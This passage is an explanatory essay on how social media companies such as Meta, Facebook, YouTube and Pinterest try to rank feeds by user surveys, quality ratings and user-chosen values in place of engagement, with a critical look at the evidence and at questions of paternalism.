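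Whether the result really measures value is harder to establish. Milli, Belli and Hardt take five kinds of evidence from the standard handbook on educational and psychological testing:

- The recorded behaviours cover enough of what "value" means.
- People do these things for the reasons the designers assume.
- The results relate to one another as expected.
- The measure agrees with other evidence, such as survey answers.
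- Using the measure has good consequences.

They tested only the third. They reported no engagement figures because they intended their measure to differ from engagement. But they also didn't report whether users were better off when Twitter ranked by it.

### Asking people about single posts

A more direct method is to ask people. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual items, such as "Is this post worth your time?" In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted answers to that question in its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

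Meta reports that it had been using rules of thumb to guess which of Facebook's short videos matched a viewer's interests, and that viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches. A model trained on viewers' survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In A/B tests with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

The survey model's inputs include the main ranking system's predictions about behaviour, so a few people's answers shape how the system interprets everyone's behaviour, much as the anchor does in the Twitter method. This makes a sparse survey useful, but most people's "stated preferences" are still guesses based on what they do. Those guesses may remain wrong for someone who watches videos for unusual reasons and never answers a survey.

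### Choosing a question that predicts retention

Meta's researchers have also compared survey questions. Bakhshi and colleagues asked people who had just seen a recommended video how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts of that kind. They call the answer "retentive relevance". Other users answered one of two existing questions, either whether the video was worth their time or whether it matched their interests. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries. The researchers then tested whether the answers helped a model predict who would return the next day.

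| Information given to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% |
| The same, plus "likely to return" | 83.0% |

Asking people whether they would return unsurprisingly predicted their return best, but also knowing whether they found a video worth their time didn't improve the prediction at all. The question about time seems closer to what people value, but a company that selects questions by how well they predict retention would drop it. Someone who wants to stop watching gambling clips but can't could truthfully answer that they are "very likely" to return for more.

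The researchers then trained a model to predict the answers and added it to the ranking system of a large video platform. The system moved a video up if the predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76, moved it down if it was below 0.38, and otherwise left it alone. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. The researchers describe these changes as percentage points, but sessions per user is a count, so they are probably percentage changes.

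The fall in complaints is better evidence that users benefited than the tiny increase in visits. The paper's title refers to "long-term user value", but the test lasted only two weeks, and the abstract of the published version, by Bakhshi and colleagues, uses the more accurate phrase "short-horizon retention outcomes".

### Rating the quality of posts

Companies also use quality ratings, which score a post regardless of who sees it. Google pays people to rate search results using a long set of guidelines, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Participants in the workshop generally believed that giving weight to such ratings often increases long-run retention.

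Cunningham and colleagues cite two tests in which the short-run and long-run effects were opposite. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a control group. Facebook removed many quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. A two-week test of either change would probably have led the company to the wrong decision, even by its own commercial standards.

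In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix (2024) that it is hard to persuade colleagues that something that lowers today's metrics will help in two years, when nobody can be sure it will.

Pinterest uses in-app surveys and independent quality assessments, often labelled by hand, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. It worked with the Integrity Institute and UC Berkeley on a guide that encourages other companies to do the same. MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets As It Shifts Signals* reports that the guide also warns against relying too heavily on these signals, because doing so could make the product worse for users.

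These companies still often judge success by retention. Meta says every use of its interest survey improved its top-level retention metric, and Bakhshi and colleagues describe the rise in sessions as their most critical result. This gives a company a commercial reason to listen to its users only when doing so brings them back. If a survey-based ranking made people happier but they opened the app less often, it would score worse by this standard.

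Judging changes by wellbeing instead would be difficult. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. Zuckerberg justified Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" partly by research on wellbeing. The company later surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in wellbeing between those with the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months. Narrower aims are easier to measure. One platform said it was possible to reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers, but quite difficult to improve their general wellbeing.

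### Writing values into the formula

A company could also let people name the values they want in their feeds instead of trying to infer what they value. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that does this for X. They started with 145 values from six published lists, including general theories of human values and studies of what people want from social media. They removed any that a language model couldn't identify in a single post, then merged those that usually appeared together, which left 78. Users choose how much more or less they want to see of any value, and the extension reorders their feed to match.

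Removing values that don't apply to single posts makes the tool workable, but it also limits what users can ask for. The list therefore excludes "diversity of content", which is a feature of a whole feed, and control over the recommender.

In the first study, ten of twelve people preferred the full list to a shorter one drawn from a single theory. In the second, 257 people used either the full list or a shorter one. They generally wanted more posts that were cheerful, useful or wise, and less spam.

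*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues' study of X. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite each other. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for every value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores.

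For example, suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post about a nurse winning an award scores 5 for caring and 4 for achievement, for a total of 5 − 2 = 3. A post about neighbours cooking for a sick family scores 4 for caring and 0 for achievement, for a total of 4, so it ranks first. Like Facebook's points system, this formula is value-laden by trade-off, but here the user decides how much of one value to give up for another.

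To test whether people could recognise the results, the researchers showed participants two unlabelled feeds made from posts in their own X feed, one ranked by values and the other by X. When the researchers ranked by one of the participant's most important values, 141 people picked the correct feed 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a second study, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one value were right 73% of the time, and those who changed several were right 62% of the time. Combining values evidently makes it harder for people to see whether the system did what they asked.

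People may recognise a feed without preferring it. Each person used the system for a single session, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone would choose it over the ordinary feed for a longer period. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.06) between the order of posts in the two feeds, and concluded that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But the correlation shows only that the orders differ, since a feed sorted by the length of each post might also have a correlation near zero.

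According to the labels, values focused on the individual appeared much more strongly in the existing feeds than values focused on society, averaging 4.14 and 1.55 on the researchers' scale. Pleasure and novelty were the strongest of all. This fits the argument by Bernstein and colleagues that engagement ranking favours individual experience, but doesn't prove it. The researchers didn't compare these feeds with chronological ones, and people may post more about pleasure than about social security.

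### Are stated preferences any more reliable?

All of these methods except quality ratings depend at some point on people telling a company what they want, and their answers depend partly on how the company asks. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Participants also said it was hard to get users to give answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

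The available options matter too. In Kolluri and colleagues' second study, people who chose from a short list gave equality an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full list gave it 0.07. The researchers suggest that people with more choice replaced equality with more precise values, such as compassion or tolerance. They may be right, but the weight on equality still depended on what else the designers had listed.

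Defenders of surveys can reply that clicks have similar problems, since they depend on what the company puts on the screen. Surveys and clicks also have different weaknesses, so combining them can help reveal errors in both. Researchers can reduce the bias in surveys, too. Bakhshi and colleagues included people who had skipped the video, and adjusted for the kinds of people who tend not to answer. In the audit of Twitter's feed, ranking by what people said they wanted produced a less angry feed than ranking by engagement. Stated preferences can therefore improve a feed even if they aren't an exact record of what people value.

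### Will people use the controls?

Letting users set their own values helps only those who do it. On most platforms, no more than a few per cent of users change any ranking control other than whom they follow. Jonathan Stray, who led the large re-ranking experiment, told Hendrix that companies therefore "have to get the defaults right".

An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a court case, shows how much defaults matter. When people had to turn on a setting to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, compared with 35% who left the counts hidden when that was the default. The other 65% turned the counts back on, so people will use a control if they notice it and care about the result.

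Better design can get more people to use a control. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold through changes such as making the control easier to find. Facebook put a small X on every post and found that a model trained on this kind of negative feedback raised the share of posts people considered worth their time by 3.3% and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%. Feedback from people who press the button can therefore improve the feeds of people who don't. This influence over other people's feeds also gives people a reason to misuse the button, and some already report posts strategically to reduce the posts' reach.

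In other designs, users describe what they want. *Paper Skygest* (2026) notes that Instagram has launched a page where people select topics for their feeds, while Bluesky lets them choose between feeds that other people have built. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an experiment comparing feeds that people specify themselves with feeds they describe to an AI interviewer, which asks about their purpose, topics and preferred tone. An interview could help people who don't know which of 78 values to choose, but somebody still has to decide what the interviewer asks.

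### Whose values should a feed serve?

Because most people keep the default, a company that ranks by anything other than engagement is largely choosing for them. Critics call this paternalism, and Hendrix told Stray and Iyer that platforms were in effect making "social engineering decisions". Iyer replied that "everything is a choice", and that ranking political and health content by engagement is not a natural state. Facebook already treated such content differently. In 2021 it stopped ranking political posts higher when people were likely to comment on or share them, and two other platforms at the workshop said they also used modified rankings for political and health content.

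Iyer's reply shows that a company can't avoid the decision by keeping engagement ranking, but the alternatives can still differ in how much they respect users. A company that demotes insults, says so and lets people turn the change off leaves users more freedom than one that demotes them secretly.

A company can even use surveys to hide its own judgement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it can try different wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. The answers still came from users, so the survey had some independent value. But if staff choose a question because its answers support a decision they already favour, those answers are weak evidence that users share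 their view.

Letting users choose their own values largely avoids paternalism, but their choices may conflict with what is good for other people. In Kolluri and colleagues' second study, 43% of people with the full list wanted less "collectivism" in their feeds. Someone could also turn down tolerance and turn up reputation and power, and the system would apply those settings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that people may end up seeing only posts that reinforce their views.

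There is also some evidence that the conflict may be smaller than critics fear. The 47 participants who could adjust all 19 values ended up with feeds that contained more of every group of values, but concern for others increased much more (4.47) than self-enhancement (1.27). However, people may choose more admirable values when researchers are watching, and their choices may change after months of ordinary use.

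Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest, as one safeguard, limiting how far anyone can move a value from what other people choose. For instance, the system could stop a user from reducing tolerance below the level chosen by the lowest tenth of users. This is less paternalistic than imposing one ranking on everybody, because most people would never reach the limit. But it restricts the people whose values differ most from the majority's, and it offers little protection if the majority is intolerant.
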